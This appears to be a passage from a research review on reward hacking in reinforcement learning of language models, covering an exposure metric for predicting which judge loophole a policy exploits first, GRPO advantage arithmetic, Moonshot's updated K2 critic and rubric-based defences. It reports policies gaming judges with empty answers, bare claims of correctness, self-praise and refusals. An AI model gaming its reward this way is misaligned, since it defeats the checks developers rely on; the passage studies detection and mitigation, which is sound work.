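A developer could also look for weaknesses before training begins. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, argue that testing the judge alone is not enough. A policy can only learn an exploit that it sometimes produces by chance, so they multiply how often the policy produces a pattern, $p$, by how often the judge wrongly accepts it, $a$. With $N$ responses per training step, the result is the pattern's exposure:

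$$E = N\,p\,a.$$

Their runs used 256 responses per step. A pattern that appears in 4% of responses and fools the judge half the time has an exposure of 256 × 0.04 × 0.5, or about 5.1 rewarded responses per step. A pattern that appears in 0.5% of responses and fools the judge 90% of the time has an exposure of about 1.2. The policy should therefore exploit the first pattern sooner, even though the second fools the judge more often when it appears.

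Lyu and colleagues, from Columbia University, studied judge exploitation on mathematics problems using 14 known patterns, including empty answers and bare claims to be correct. A 1.5-billion-parameter policy produced these patterns by itself in only 19 of 174,760 responses, so the researchers added them to its fine-tuning data in different amounts before training it with GRPO. Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 36 main runs. The pattern with the highest exposure took hold first in all 12, while the one the judge accepted most often came first in only 6.

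The prediction also held in six further runs, with only two added patterns each, for which they recorded it in advance. Exposure correctly predicted both the first exploit and roughly when it would begin. It also predicted exploits better than the judge's overall accuracy did. One judge that was 97.9% accurate was exploited in all three of its runs on hard problems, but the model it was fine-tuned from, which was 93.3% accurate, was exploited in only one. The more accurate judge accepted two of the patterns on more than 60% of problems, while the less accurate one accepted them on 13% and 37%.

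Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, which follows from how GRPO calculates advantages. If the judge accepts a share $q$ of a group of eight responses, each accepted response has an advantage of

$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}.$$

A successful exploit has a larger advantage when few honest answers receive the reward. On hard problems, the vulnerable judges accepted about 20% of responses early in training, so a successful exploit had an advantage of about 1.9. On easy problems, they accepted about 65%, so the advantage was 0.7.

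Not every judge had these weaknesses. Of two 2026 models that the researchers tested, Qwen3.6-35B accepted one pattern on 84.7% of problems but almost never accepted the others, while Qwen3.8-27B accepted each pattern on at most 1.5%. However, those patterns were already public, and a policy may find new ones.

The method should suit some writing exploits better than others. Ordinary responses already vary in length, and some praise themselves, so a developer could measure the exposure of length and self-praise before training. The invented rules in Liu and colleagues' study were probably almost absent at the start and became useful only after hundreds of steps. A single audit would probably miss them, so the developer would need to repeat it during training. Writing also has no answer key to show when the judge has wrongly accepted a response.

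To detect reward hacking without an answer key, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, add known biases to a rubric-based judge and watch for when a policy starts to exploit each one. They study how easily a policy discovers different biases and how far it can exploit them. They also test an AI agent that looks for the start of reward hacking in training logs.

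### Updating the judge during training

If a policy exploits a fixed judge, one response is to keep training the judge as the policy changes. Moonshot did this with Kimi K2. For open-ended requests, K2 acts as its own critic and compares its responses in pairs. It judges them by general criteria such as clarity, by the rules against self-praise, and by rubrics that people wrote for particular requests. Throughout reinforcement learning, Moonshot trained the critic on K2's latest answers to tasks that a program can check. The company says this improves the critic's judgement on tasks without checkable answers.

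This could work for some exploits. If K2 began to praise its own wrong answers in mathematics, training on the program's labels would teach the critic to ignore the praise, and the critic might then ignore it in essays too. But the labels could not correct a bias that affects only stories, such as favoring a certain kind of ending.

Moonshot's published results do not show how much the updates helped.

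| What Moonshot states | What it measured |
|---|---|
| Updating the critic on checkable tasks improves its judgement of open-ended ones | No comparison with a fixed critic |
| The rules against praise and self-justification are meant to eliminate reward hacking | No comparison without the rules |
| K2 writes well | 85.0% on Arena-Hard's creative prompts; a 65.4% win rate against ChatGPT-4o on an in-house Chinese test; fifth place in a public ranking based on more than 3,000 blind votes |
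| A sentence-level judge, used as a reward, improves faithfulness | A hallucination rate of 1.1% on one test and 7.4% on another, but no comparison without that judge |

The public votes are the best evidence here on writing because they came from people rather than a language model. The Arena-Hard score is weaker evidence because Liu and colleagues' Llama policy reached 89.6% on the same test by exploiting the judge. But all these results are for the finished model, which also depended on its size, its data and the rest of its training. Moonshot has not disclosed the training methods for K2.6, a later version.

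The earlier comparisons with frozen versions of MetaRM and RLAC's critic give more direct evidence that updating a judge can help when new labels are available. But writing has no equivalent of RLAC's check against Wikipedia, so new labels would have to come from people or from another judge.

Labels from a stronger judge could make the problem worse. If Liu and colleagues had updated their small judge using GPT-OSS-120B's scores for the policy's latest responses, the small judge would have learned to reward the refusals, because GPT-OSS-120B gave them high scores. A human reader would probably have rejected the refusals at once.

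*Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) trains a critic to give feedback that suits the current policy. In one version, the policy revises its response after reading the critique, and a judge compares the revision with the original. The critic receives a reward of 1 if the revision is better, 0.5 if it is about equal and 0 if it is worse. The judge doesn't see the critique, so a persuasive critique cannot influence it directly. But a revision that exploited the judge would still earn the critic full reward.

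Updating a judge also cannot fix every problem with it. *RLVP* (2026) used the same model as both policy and critic in agent tasks, where the critic looked for broken rules. In one experiment, the critic caught every violation but still failed as a training reward, while a program that checked the rules succeeded in every run. A frozen critic failed in the same way, so changes in the critic during training did not cause the failure. The paper attributes it to the critic's false-alarm rate of about 6%. Moonshot's method gave its critic new labels from a program, so this experiment does not test that method.

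Even a successful correction may not last long. In two runs, Lyu and colleagues repeated the training with the policy's first exploit blocked. The policy learned another exploit after a delay of only 10 steps in one run and 20 in the other, out of 300. In runs without blocking, the policy sometimes switched later to an exploit that the judge accepted more often. A developer would therefore have to keep looking for new exploits and label them faster than the policy could learn them.

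Some researchers change the rubric instead of the judge. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly leaves out some criteria at each training step, so the policy cannot keep optimising for the same list. To monitor exploitation, it has a stronger judge from a different model family grade the same responses, and measures how many criteria only the training judge marks as met. Leaving out criteria does not address faults that the rubric doesn't cover, such as the false claims in Mahmoud and colleagues' medical answers. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to find and repair a rubric's defects before training starts.
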